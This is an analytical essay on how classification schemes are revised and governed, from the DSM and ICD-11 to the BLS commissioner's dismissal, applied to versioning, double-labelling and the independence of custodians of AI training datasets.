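The DSM's second edition, from 1968, listed homosexuality as a sexual deviation. Psychoanalysts who defended the listing relied mainly on their own patients. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had instead given personality tests to 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men who were not in therapy, matched for age, intelligence and education. Experts who read the results without knowing each man's orientation could not tell the groups apart, and rated them as equally well adjusted. Her sample did not represent all homosexual men, because it was small and she had found many of the men through a gay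 organisation. But even a modest number of healthy homosexual men counts against the claim that homosexuality is itself a disorder.

The association took little notice until activists disrupted its annual meeting in 1970. In 1971 Frank Kameny, an astronomer who had lost his government job for being gay, seized the microphone. The next year a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, addressed his colleagues in a mask as "Dr. H. Anonymous". Robert Spitzer, who sat on the association's committee on classification, met protesters at a conference and arranged for them to present their evidence to the committee. He then proposed a general test: a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair functioning. Homosexuality did neither in many people, so by this test it was not a disorder.

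On 15 December 1973 the trustees voted 13 to 0, with two abstentions, to remove homosexuality from the list. They replaced it with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose orientation troubled them. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in April 1974 the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Before the vote, leading members had sent a letter urging colleagues to uphold the change. The letter did not mention that the National Gay Task Force had helped write it and had paid for the mailing.

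Protest and evidence both decided this revision. Hooker's results had been in print for 16 years before the committee heard from the activists, and the committee would probably have waited longer without them. But protest could not change what her experts had found in the test results. The referendum was a poor way to settle the matter, because members were voting on a question of fact that few of them had studied. In a magazine survey a few years later, 69% of the first 2,500 psychiatrists to reply still considered homosexuality usually a pathological adaptation.

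The result stands despite the undisclosed letter. The best objection to it is that Spitzer wrote his test with this case in mind, and a definition made to fit one case is suspect until someone applies it to others. The association did so in 1980, when the third edition of its manual used a similar definition for every disorder.

### Gender incongruence changes chapters

ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. In ICD-11, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2019, WHO replaced it with "gender incongruence" and put this in a new chapter on sexual health, so it is no longer classed as a mental disorder. WHO didn't delete the category altogether, as the psychiatrists had done with homosexuality, because many health systems pay only for treatment that has a code.

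The old placement assumed that distress is part of the condition. To test this, Rebeca Robles and colleagues interviewed 250 transgender adults at a clinic in Mexico City for a study published in 2016. Of the participants, 76% reported social rejection and 63% violence because of their gender identity. Rejection and violence predicted distress and impairment better than gender incongruence did. Researchers elsewhere later repeated the study. The Mexico City study relied on people's memories of adolescence and on patients of one clinic, so it is decent but not conclusive evidence that much of the distress comes from how others treat transgender people.

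WHO said it moved the code because calling the condition a mental disorder caused stigma. That was a practical reason, and no study could have shown which chapter the code belonged in. Transgender groups had campaigned for the change for years, and Denmark had already removed the diagnosis from its own list of mental disorders. Many campaigners also wanted WHO to drop the category for children, since children need no medical treatment for incongruence before puberty, but WHO kept it, partly so that families could get counselling.

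So evidence weakened the case for the old chapter, and WHO chose the new one on a value judgment that campaigners had pressed. This doesn't discredit the revision, because WHO stated the value judgment openly and anyone can dispute it separately from the evidence. The DSM still includes a related diagnosis, "gender dysphoria". Moving it to the manual's chapter for conditions that are not mental disorders could have left patients without coverage, because insurers generally don't pay for treatment under those codes.

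### Gaming disorder enters the ICD

ICD-11 also introduced gaming disorder. A person with the disorder can't control their gaming, gives it priority over other activities, and keeps playing despite the harm. For a diagnosis, this behavior must seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year.

In 2017 and 2018, groups led by Espen Aarseth and Antonius van Rooij objected that most of the evidence for gaming disorder came from questionnaires given to ordinary players, that researchers had borrowed the criteria from drug use and gambling, and that heavy play could be a symptom of depression. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and other supporters of the diagnosis replied that clinics were already treating people with these problems and needed a shared definition. In surveys of 18,932 people in four countries, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues found that at most about 1% might qualify for a similar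 diagnosis. American psychiatrists had reviewed much of the same literature for DSM-5 and listed the condition only as needing further study.

WHO faced pressure both for and against the category. Games companies lobbied against it. Critics of WHO published a private remark by one of its officials about pressure from Asian countries, and WHO had held its first expert meetings on the subject in Tokyo, Seoul and Hong Kong. The choice of cities is weak evidence of improper influence, because doctors there were seeing many of the patients.

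This is the least well supported of the three revisions. Because the diagnosis requires serious impairment, doctors are unlikely to give it to people who are merely keen players, but the evidence in 2018 favored the American decision to wait. After the vote, South Korea's health ministry welcomed the category, but its culture ministry, which promotes the games industry, opposed adopting it.

WHO handled another disputed addition more cautiously. ICD-11 has a chapter of traditional medicine diagnoses with roots in ancient China, which critics feared would lend support to treatments that have not passed trials. The chapter is optional, countries cannot use it to report causes of death, and coders who use it must also add an ordinary diagnosis. A dataset's custodian could treat a contested label similarly by publishing it in a separate layer that no filter uses.

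Another proposal, *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* (Mirhom, 2026), argues for a separate diagnosis because clinicians now have to record the condition as a form of another disorder. Mirhom cites the nature of the illness and a growing body of research, and adds that a widely discussed criminal case rightly raises the question. The case is a fair reason for the committee to consider the proposal soon, but one patient can't show where the boundary of a diagnosis should lie.

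### Drug-industry money on the panels

A company may gain from a new or wider diagnosis if its product can treat the condition. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, Davis, Diianni and colleagues searched a federal database of industry payments for the 92 US physicians who worked on the 2022 revision. They found that 55 of them (60%) had received a total of $14.2 million between 2016 and 2019.

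The money, about 70% of it research funding, was very unevenly spread. According to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual’s revision had pharma funding*, the 12-person panel on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million, including $2.7 million for one member. MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding* reports that one physician received less than $14. BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* reports that only two of the six task force members in the study received any money, each less than $800. Such ties are common in medicine. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites research in which 45% of the people who wrote medical guidelines had at least one conflict of interest.

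The association replied that it had barred anyone with more than $5,000 in industry income from making decisions about the revision. Other contributors had to declare their interests on forms, which the association's conflict-of-interest committee checked. Text by people with flagged interests got an extra review, and the association says it deleted any content that showed possible bias. The study calls the payments "undisclosed" because the association did not publish the forms, although it had done so for DSM-5.

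The study doesn't show that money changed a diagnosis. Lisa Cosgrove, who led it, told The Transmitter that nobody can tell whether it did, because the association published no record of the panels' reasoning. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on movement disorders, said it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to find enough experts without industry ties. Cosgrove told MDedge that there are hundreds of such experts in every field. The association could test both claims by advertising the panel seats.

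An earlier dispute shows that the reported share of people with industry ties depends on the period and the group counted. *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* (Cosgrove and Krimsky, 2012) reported industry ties for 69% of the DSM-5 task force, up from 57% for the previous edition. The association replied in *Article Misrepresents Industry Ties of DSM Workers* (Psychiatric News, 2012) that 72% of its members working on the manual had none. Both figures could be right, because Cosgrove and Krimsky counted the three years before each person's appointment to the task force, while the association counted the latest year and included all 153 people on the task force and panels.

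Cosgrove and Krimsky also found gaps in the rules for DSM-5. Members could receive up to $10,000 a year from industry and hold up to $50,000 in drug-company shares, and they did not have to report unrestricted research grants. No member declared giving promotional talks for a drug company, because they could list the fees as "honoraria" on the form. A web search found that 15% of panel members had said elsewhere that they belonged to a company's speakers' bureau or advisory board.

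Disclosure alone may not help. The *PLoS Medicine* editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) cites evidence that it can make bias worse. In one experiment, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their interest, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

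Davis and colleagues propose a presumption against conflicts of interest. If a panel can't find an independent expert, someone with industry ties may advise it but may not vote. The rule would suit dataset panels because AI companies have an interest in how strict a filter is, and 23 of them helped draft China's safety standard. Their engineers could explain the drawbacks of a threshold without voting on it.

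### Plans for the next manual

The association wants to replace occasional editions with an online manual that it can update as research appears. By 2018 it was considering proposals between editions, according to Psychiatric News' *Experts Discuss Steps Being Made to Ensure DSM Is Living Document* (2018). A standing committee still considers these proposals, while a second committee, set up in 2024, plans the next manual.

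That second committee's proposals appear in the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). Clinicians would record the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, a diagnosis as specific as the evidence allows, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The committee also wants to change "Statistical" in the manual's title to "Scientific". In January the association had no strict timeline and had not settled the name, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*. By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) treated the new name as decided.

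The biological part will start nearly empty. Jonathan Alpert, a vice chair of the committee, said on the American Psychiatric Association's podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders* that Alzheimer's disease is the only psychiatric condition with validated biomarkers. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) objects that the plans leave open the main question of whether the diagnoses match real illnesses. The criticism is fair, because adding information about a category doesn't show that its boundary is in the right place.

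Frequent updates also have a drawback. Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* points out that drug approvals and insurance coverage depend on the manual's categories, so patients can lose access to treatment when a definition changes. The association has not decided how often to update. WHO makes small changes to ICD-11 often and large ones rarely. It can add search terms at any time and detailed codes every year, but it changes the codes countries use for international reporting only every five years.

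### Coding the same deaths twice

A revision changes the counts even when nothing has happened to anyone's health. To measure the effect, statisticians use double coding: they classify one set of cases under both the old scheme and the new. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 American deaths from 1996, about 80% of that year's total, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause $i$, the comparability ratio is

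$$C_i = \frac{D_{i,\text{ICD-10}}}{D_{i,\text{ICD-9}}}$$

where $D$ is the number of deaths. The final ratios, on CDC's *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US public health agency, differ little from the preliminary ones:

| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 | ICD-10 counts "Alzheimer's-type dementia", which ICD-9 put under another heading |
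| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 | ICD-10 more often treats pneumonia as the result of another illness |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 | 0.9852 | ICD-10 ignores "cardiac arrest" if the certificate gives a more specific cause |

Without the ratios, someone comparing 1998 with 1999 could mistake the change in categories for a sharp rise in deaths from Alzheimer's and a sharp fall in deaths from pneumonia. Multiplying each cause's 1998 figure by its ratio makes it comparable with the 1999 figure.

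Double coding can also expose a bad rule before it does much damage. ICD-10 at first reduced the number of deaths attributed to motor vehicle accidents by 15%, because it required the certificate to make clear that a *motor* vehicle was involved. American officials decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough, and the ratio rose from 0.8527 to 0.9754. Other shifts came from errors. Faulty tables in the coding software caused part of the fall in recorded deaths from viral hepatitis.

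A ratio can be near 1 even when many deaths change category. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, although many deaths had moved in from pneumonia and others had moved out to HIV. Ratios also go out of date. In 1998, ICD-9 coders assigned 22,725 deaths to Alzheimer's disease and 15,672 to presenile dementia. Nearly all of the presenile dementia deaths would move to Alzheimer's under ICD-10, which gives a ratio of about 1.69. This is well above the 1996 figure because doctors had begun to write "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often. CDC warns against applying a national ratio to one age group, sex or race, since each has its own mix of causes.

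The preliminary study was missing most of the hardest cases. The software had rejected over 450,000 death certificates, and coders had processed only 13,703 of them by hand in time for the study. A dataset team would have the same problem if it double-labeled only the items its program could easily label.

### Using the ratio on a dataset

Suppose a custodian widens the definition of "toxic", and the number of items with that label rises from 400 in last year's sample to 700 in this year's sample of the same size. That looks like a rise of 75%. But double labelling shows that the new definition yields 1.55 times as many toxic items as the old one, so last year's sample would have had about $400 \times 1.55 = 620$ under the new definition. The real rise is $700/620 - 1$, or about 13%.

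Even the 13% is uncertain. Let $a$ be the number of double-labelled items that have the label under both schemes, $b$ the number that have it only under the old one, and $c$ the number that have it only under the new one. Then

$$C = \frac{a+c}{a+b}, \qquad \text{SE}(\ln C) \approx \sqrt{\frac{b+c}{(a+b)(a+c)}}$$

If the team double-labels 2,000 items, and 80 keep the label while another 44 gain it, the ratio is 1.55, with a 95% interval of about 1.36 to 1.77. The two yearly samples also vary by chance, and with that variation included, the real change could be anywhere from a 6% fall to a 35% rise.

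That second source of error is easy to forget. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* adjusts the state's 1998 deaths from septicaemia to 379, with an interval of about 375 to 383. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the ratio, although chance alone could move a yearly count of that size by about 38 in either direction.

A dataset team can often avoid the ratio by relabelling all of last year's sample under the new definition, which takes little work when a program attaches the labels. The ratio is most useful when people do the labelling, or when the team has had to delete the old items.

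### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that shows where each old category goes in the new scheme. Merging categories is simple, as when ICD-9's three codes for ordinary high blood pressure became one code in ICD-10, but nobody can tell from the new code which of the three was originally used. Splitting a category is harder because someone has to choose among the new codes. ICD-9 had one code for a heart attack and ICD-10 has six, depending on its site, so a coder needs the original certificate to pick the right one.

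When a category splits, a crosswalk can still estimate totals. If $n_i$ is the number of items in old class $i$, and double labelling shows that a share $p_{ij}$ of them belongs in new class $j$, the estimated size of the new class is

$$\hat n_j = \sum_i n_i\,p_{ij}$$

Suppose a custodian takes labour disputes out of "Business", and 5% of the double-labelled business pages are about disputes. A corpus with 10,000 business pages then has about 500 on labour disputes, but the crosswalk doesn't show which ones they are. If a team picked 500 at random and labelled them "Labour disputes", the total would be about right, but most of the pages would be about other business topics, such as quarterly earnings, and a model would be trained on them under the wrong label.

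### Rules for versions and for models already trained

1. Give every scheme a version number, and store it with each label. Change the main number whenever a boundary moves, even if the class keeps its name.
2. Never give a retired label a new meaning. If "toxic" now covers something different, call the new class "toxic-2" or choose another word.
3. Set the pace by the effect. Corrections to examples can go out at any time, but changes to boundaries should wait for a fixed date, unless the error is doing serious harm.
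4. Before adopting a new version, label a random sample under both schemes, with extra items from rare classes and the hard cases included. Weight the extra items so that the ratios still describe the whole collection.
5. Publish the crosswalk, the ratios and the items labelled twice. The National Center for Health Statistics, which compiles US death statistics, offers the data from its ICD-9 and ICD-10 study for download.
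6. Measure the ratios again if the material changes, and separately for each language or dialect.
7. Keep the old version available to researchers, except for labels that are themselves harmful. Tell everyone known to have copied these.
8. List the models and filters that depend on each version. Retrain a filter when its definition changes, and run the old and new filters side by side on the same pages before switching.
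9. State the scheme's version in a model's documentation. A new label does nothing to a model that has already learned from the old one.
10. Test the older model on the items whose class has changed. If its answers show the fault that prompted the revision, try further training on corrected examples first. In *Alignment Pretraining*, good examples added in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as examples added throughout. If that fails, retrain the model or withdraw it from the uses where the fault matters.
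11. When comparing an old model with a new one, score both under both versions of the scheme. Otherwise a model can seem to have become more toxic, or less, because the custodian changed a definition.

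## Protecting the custodian from political pressure

Version numbers and double-labelled samples are of little use if a minister can get the custodian to redefine a class with a phone call. Official statistics have faced the same political pressure for much longer, since a bad figure on prices, jobs or debt can lose a government an election. Many countries now protect their statistical offices by law, and a dataset custodian could adopt most of the same safeguards.

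Four texts set out these safeguards. The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, are ten short statements that nobody can enforce. The European Statistics Code of Practice, from 2005, is more detailed, and EU law makes parts of it binding. The UK's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament instead of to a minister. In the United States, the Evidence Act of 2018 gave statistical agencies four duties, which the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) explains. Agencies must produce relevant and timely statistics, ensure they are accurate, remain objective, and protect confidential answers. The Office of Management and Budget specified these duties in more detail in a 2024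 rule known as the Trust Regulation.

### Seven safeguards

A fixed term with limited grounds for removal prevents a government from dismissing the head of the office over an unwelcome statistic. The European code requires the law to list the grounds, which may not include anything that compromises professional independence. American law offers much weaker protection. Under the U.S. Code, the commissioner of labor statistics serves four years "unless sooner removed". The law names no grounds for removal, so four years is only the maximum length of a term.

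When statisticians control the methods, a minister cannot get a better figure by choosing another formula. The second UN principle leaves methods to professional judgment, and the Trust Regulation gives American agencies the decision. The UK makes an exception for its Retail Prices Index. Statisticians have long considered the index's formula faulty, but the finance minister must consent to any change that the Bank of England finds would seriously harm the holders of certain government bonds. The Authority proposed a better method in 2019, successive ministers withheld consent, and the change is now due in 2030. The old formula usually gives a higher inflation rate, so the delay favours bondholders over people such as students, whose loan interest follows the index.

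Announcing release dates in advance prevents a government from holding back an unfavorable figure until after an election. The Trust Regulation requires agencies to publish each year's schedule before the year begins and to explain any change. *Threats to Headline Economic Statistics* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a separate directive covers 36 headline economic indicators.

Limits on early access to official statistics stop ministers from preparing a distraction and anyone they talk to from trading on the figures. In June 2018 President Trump, who had already heard the monthly jobs figures, tweeted more than an hour before their release that he was looking forward to them, and traders acted on the hint. The UK act let ministers write their own rules on early access, and they allowed themselves 24 hours. The Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in 2017.

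Secure funding prevents a government from punishing an office through gradual budget cuts. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 main US statistical agencies have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since 2009. Even when the legislature approves money, an office may not get all of it. Congress gave the National Center for Education Statistics $315 million for 2025, but its department and the White House budget office agreed to spend only $154 million. Johnson suggests paying for essential data through mandatory spending, which doesn't depend on a yearly vote, or through the Treasury or the Federal Reserve, both of which rely on the data.

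Publishing methods keeps an agency from changing them quietly. The Trust Regulation requires the agencies it covers to publish their procedures, the known weaknesses of their data, and any errors they find after release. Outsiders can then repeat some of the work and tell whether a figure changed because the economy changed or because the method did.

An outside regulator checks the office's work and can rebuke ministers so that the head of the office doesn't have to. In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police crime figures because it doubted that forces were recording crimes reliably. In 2017 its chair publicly accused the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, of misusing official statistics on payments to the EU. But the Authority also runs the Office for National Statistics, the country's largest producer of statistics, so it partly regulates itself. Under the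 American rule, each department's inspector general does the checking, but the president can usually dismiss them.

### Argentina, Greece and Canada

In January 2007 Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. The secretary for domestic trade, Guillermo Moreno, had demanded the names of the shops where the institute collected prices, which the law kept confidential. An official with that list could have pressed those shops to hold their prices down. For years afterwards, the official inflation rate was about half of most private estimates, or even lower. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from a supermarket's website and found average inflation of about 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, compared with an official rate of about 8%.

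Argentina's low official inflation figure saved the government money on inflation-linked bonds. When private economists published higher estimates, officials fined them in 2011. Opposition members of Congress, whose immunity protected them, then began publishing an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013, and a new government rebuilt the index in 2016. Every safeguard inside the statistics institute had failed, but outsiders could still check the figure by collecting prices from shops. People outside a dataset project are in a worse position, because they can't recover documents that the custodian has thrown away.

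Greece's case was partly about how to classify public enterprises. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the International Monetary Fund, took over the country's new statistical authority in August 2010. That autumn the authority raised the estimate of the 2009 budget deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of national output. Some of the increase came from reclassifying 17 public enterprises from companies to government, as European accounting rules require when an enterprise's sales cover less than half of its production costs. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the figures without reservation.

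Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged Georgiou in 2013 with inflating the deficit. Courts eventually cleared him of that, but in 2017 an appeal court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had not put the figures to a vote of the authority's board. The European code gives the authority's head sole responsibility for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece's highest court had treated him unfairly by ignoring his request to refer the question to the EU's own court. Georgiou served his full five-year term, but having a fixed term did not protect him from prosecution. He needed legal immunity for professional decisions made in good faith, and a clear rule about who makes those decisions.

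In 2010 Canada's cabinet changed how census data was collected, without altering any figures. It replaced the compulsory long form, which went to one household in five, with a voluntary survey, arguing that the state should not threaten people with jail for refusing to answer personal questions. The industry minister also suggested that the statistical office was comfortable with the plan. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, resigned on 21 July and wrote that a voluntary survey could not replace a compulsory census.

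Sheikh was right about the data. The response rate fell from about 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011, and the office withheld results for about a quarter of Canada's municipalities as too unreliable. The cabinet was entitled to decide that privacy mattered more, but not to claim that its statisticians saw no loss of quality, and Sheikh had no way to correct that claim while he kept his job. A later government restored the long form. In 2017 Parliament gave the chief statistician control of methods, a five-year term, protection from dismissal without cause, and the right to require ministers to publish their directions in writing.

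Sheikh's successor, Wayne Smith, resigned in 2016 over a central government agency's control of his office's computers. He said this control gave the agency an effective veto over his office's work. The Trust Regulation addresses this problem by letting an agency obtain software or services elsewhere if its department can't supply them properly. A dataset custodian who labels documents on a ministry's machines would need the same right.

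### The dismissal of an American commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump accused the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the figures and fired her that afternoon. The Senate had confirmed her 86 to 8, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*. Treasury & Risk's *Former BLS Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired Over Jobs Data* (2025) reproduces the two-sentence dismissal email, which gave no reason.

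A commissioner could not have done what the president alleged. William Beach, whom Trump appointed to the post in his first term, said in PBS's *Firing of labor statistics head undermines trust in key data* that the commissioner does not help collect the data or calculate the results. Erica Groshen, commissioner from 2013 to 2017, told Aspen Public Radio (2025) that the commissioner sees the numbers only once they are final and mostly approves the accompanying text. Large revisions have an ordinary cause, which is that many employers reply too late to be counted in the first estimate.

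A commissioner has much more influence over several years, because the Trust Regulation makes the head of an agency responsible for its methods and products. A commissioner who wanted the statistics to look better could shrink a survey that produced unwelcome results, back a new method because its results were more favorable, or promote like-minded staff. The choice of commissioner therefore matters a great deal, even though the president's accusation was wrong.

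Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, then withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, 51 to 47, in a vote that also covered dozens of other nominees. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and publish the supporting research beforehand (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Hours before the vote, the bureau had announced its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's removal. No evidence of manipulation has appeared under either commissioner or in the year between them.

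The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures have held up, but the bureau itself has weakened. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the administration disbanded the bureau's advisory committees and that the Labor Department's inspector general opened an inquiry into its data in September 2025. The bureau had 2,321 employees in 2024 and 1,846 in July 2026, when 12 of its 36 leadership posts were vacant. It has cut the sample behind the consumer price index, and a 43-day government shutdown left it without an unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap in the series. Most of this stemmed from causes other than McEntarfer's dismissal, such as tight budgets and cuts across the government. The effect of the dismissal is harder to measure. In Government Executive's *The neutrality of the agency has been eliminated* (2025), employees at the bureau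 and elsewhere said they feared more interference. McEntarfer, in an interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, said that firing a chief statistician is a shock to trust with real economic costs.

Several protections have weakened in 2026. A June order made about 8,000 federal employees easier to fire, including some statisticians in the White House budget office. The same month, the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau, which is part of the department, from adding small random errors to its tables to protect people's privacy. Pierson and colleagues think the ban undermines the Trust Regulation, under which an agency chooses such methods itself. In August, the department deleted a passage from its scientific integrity policy that said findings must not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", NPR reported in *Trump officials cut political interference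 ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The administration has also proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Commerce Department, where the weaker policy would cover it too.

Despite the deletion, the Trust Regulation still requires impartial statistics free from undue influence, and a department can't repeal a federal regulation by editing its own policy. Wolfers (2026), in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics*, therefore goes too far in arguing that the deletion lets the government suppress economic data. However, the regulation is untested. Inspectors general may not begin its regular compliance reviews until 10 December 2026, and the budget office that wrote it could change it.

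### Who gave the custodian the right?

The main objection to independence has nothing to do with bad governments. It applies to a perfectly honest custodian in a healthy democracy:

1. Every category scheme contains value judgments.
2. When a public body makes value judgments on everyone's behalf, its authority has to come from voters, through people they can remove.
3. Neither voters nor their representatives can remove an independent custodian for having the wrong values.
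4. An independent custodian therefore has no authority to decide a public category scheme.

The first premise is hard to deny after reading a few schemes. The second is reasonable, but it allows elected bodies to delegate. Parliaments let courts decide what counts as negligence and let central banks set interest rates, and they can take back either power by passing a law. They can do the same with the authority of a custodian who works under a statute. The objection therefore rules out a custodian who answers to nobody, but not one whom a parliament can publicly overrule, provided that ministers can't do so privately.

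How much authority should a parliament delegate to the custodian? The usual answer is that elected bodies set the purposes and professionals set the methods. This works well for Argentina, where the purpose was to measure prices and no voter had asked for false figures. It also fits Canada fairly well, since politicians had to decide whether to compel answers, and judging how a voluntary survey would affect the data was a job for statisticians.

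Technical and political choices are hard to separate when defining categories. A parliament may ask for a count of unemployed people, but the count depends on whether "unemployed" includes people who want a job but have given up looking. The usual international definition excludes them, so a rule that looks technical decides whose trouble shows up in the headline figure. Similarly, a law might tell a custodian to keep abuse out of a public corpus. Whether the farm workers' page is abuse because it quotes the foremen's insults is a question about the law's purpose, and statistical training can't settle it.

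American rules are inconsistent about who controls statistical categories. The Trust Regulation lists "statistical classifications" among the activities that agencies control. But the budget office decides the racial categories, and a presidential appointee signed the latest ones.

A more useful test for each decision is whether two people who accept the same measurements could still disagree about it. If they couldn't, the staff should decide. For example, staff can find out how often a classifier mistakes a court report for an insult by checking a few hundred pages by hand. If they could still disagree, the staff should write out the options, measure what each would do to the corpus and to a small model, and let an accountable board choose in public. Setting a threshold usually involves both the staff and the board. Staff can estimate how many acceptable pages a 5% limit would remove, but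 the board has to decide how many acceptable pages are worth losing to keep out one offending page.

Whoever writes the options largely controls the choice, which is a reason to let outsiders add their own. Politicians also have an interest in some categories, most obviously in a class such as "harming the national image", which could cover criticism of the politicians voting on it. Classes that concern the government should need votes from the opposition as well.

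### Appointment and mandate

A dataset custodian could have a head, who runs the technical work, and a board, which decides the value questions. Suppose board members serve single terms of $T$ years, with the vacancies spread evenly. A government that lasts $g$ years then fills a share $g/T$ of the seats, and it stays short of a majority only if

$$T > 2g$$

If elections are held every four years, board members should serve staggered terms of more than eight years, so that a government fills fewer than half the seats before the next election. On a board of nine, with nine-year terms and one vacancy a year, a government would appoint four members in its first term. If re-elected, it would appoint a fifth the following year and have a majority, so each appointment should also need approval from two thirds of the legislature.

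Requiring a supermajority to appoint members can cause deadlock. In July 2026 fewer than half of the 13 main American statistical agencies had a permanent head, even though the Senate confirms nominees by simple majority. Members should therefore stay on until they are replaced. A party could then block a vote just to keep a friendly member in place, so an independent appointments commission could fill any seat for which no replacement has been approved within six months. The earlier rule for medical panels, that people with industry ties may advise but not vote, would also apply to the board.

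The head would serve one seven-year term. Only a court could remove the head, for incapacity or serious misconduct, and it would have to publish its reasons. The statute should protect the head and staff from prosecution for professional decisions made in good faith, which Greek law failed to do for Georgiou. It should also specify which decisions belong to the head and which to the board, because a Greek court convicted Georgiou over that division of authority.

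The mandate should be short enough for a legislature to debate. It might require the custodian to cover the languages and subjects that residents write about, to exclude material that is illegal to distribute, and to let the public check its compliance with both requirements. The legislature would set the custodian's budget for five years at a time, as a separate line item, and forbid the ministry to withhold any of it.

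### Who may overrule the board

Elected politicians need some way to reject a category, or the objection about authority succeeds. After the board publishes a new scheme, the legislature could have 60 days to vote it down. A minister could order a change to a definition, but only in writing and in public, and the order would lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it. Nobody outside the custodian could order a change to a particular document's label, choose the annotators or alter a test result.

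If the 60 days pass without a vote, the scheme takes effect. Postponing or suspending it later would require the same steps as changing it. Without that rule, a government could put off a finished scheme by moving a date, as the American budget office did with the 2024 race categories.

When ordered to make a change, the custodian would publish its own estimate of the effects, a right that Sheikh lacked. It could also refuse to put its quality mark on the result, as the UK Statistics Authority did with the police figures. A determined majority could still impose a bad category, which is hard to avoid in a democracy, but everyone would know who had imposed it and what effects the specialists had expected.

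### Publication and the EU's disclosure duty

Release dates matter less for a corpus than for a jobs report, because few people make financial trades based on how a corpus defines "toxic". Early access is a bigger concern, because a minister who sees the list of documents before release can ask for some to be removed without the public knowing they were ever included. The custodian should therefore give ministers the data when everyone else gets it, and publish a log of every request from a politician or an official. It should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters even one label.

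The EU's AI Act already requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. It covers open-source models too. In the European Commission's template, a provider gives the size of its data in broad bands, names the large public datasets it used, and lists the websites that supplied the most material, generally the top 10% of domains by volume. The provider also says whether it used licensed data, its users' data or text written by other models, and describes in general terms how it respected copyright and removed illegal content.

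The farm workers' union might find its website on such a list if the site was large enough, but it would not learn whether its page on dismissals had survived the filters. The template does not require providers to disclose the definitions of categories, the thresholds, each class's share of the training mix or the number of documents each filter removed. They also do not have to say who wrote and approved the scheme or what instructions the annotators had. A provider could therefore complete the template without mentioning a label such as "controversial".

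The summary has these gaps because legislators mainly wanted it to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and because the template is also meant to protect trade secrets. A public custodian has far fewer secrets to protect, so it could use the same template and add the missing items. It could reasonably withhold its exact rules against spam, since spammers would use them to avoid detection.

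### Appeals

A custodian can offer a search tool where anyone can enter a web address and see which labels the page received and what happened to it, since writing to the owners of billions of pages is impossible. An owner might then complain that a label was misapplied or that its definition is wrong.

A complaint about a wrong label should go to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision, and the reviewer should answer within about 30 days. If the complaint succeeds, staff should look for similar pages with the same error. A complaint about a definition should go to the board, which has to reply with reasons. For example, the union should complain to the board if it learns that "toxic" covers any page containing an insult, even a quoted one. A further appeal could go to an outside regulator with the power to send the decision back to be made again. The regulator should not define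 classes or run datasets itself, because it would then have the same conflict of roles as the UK Statistics Authority.

Appeals will come mostly from people with time and lawyers, so the regulator should also read a random sample of the documents that the custodian removed. If a share $p$ of the removals were improper, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

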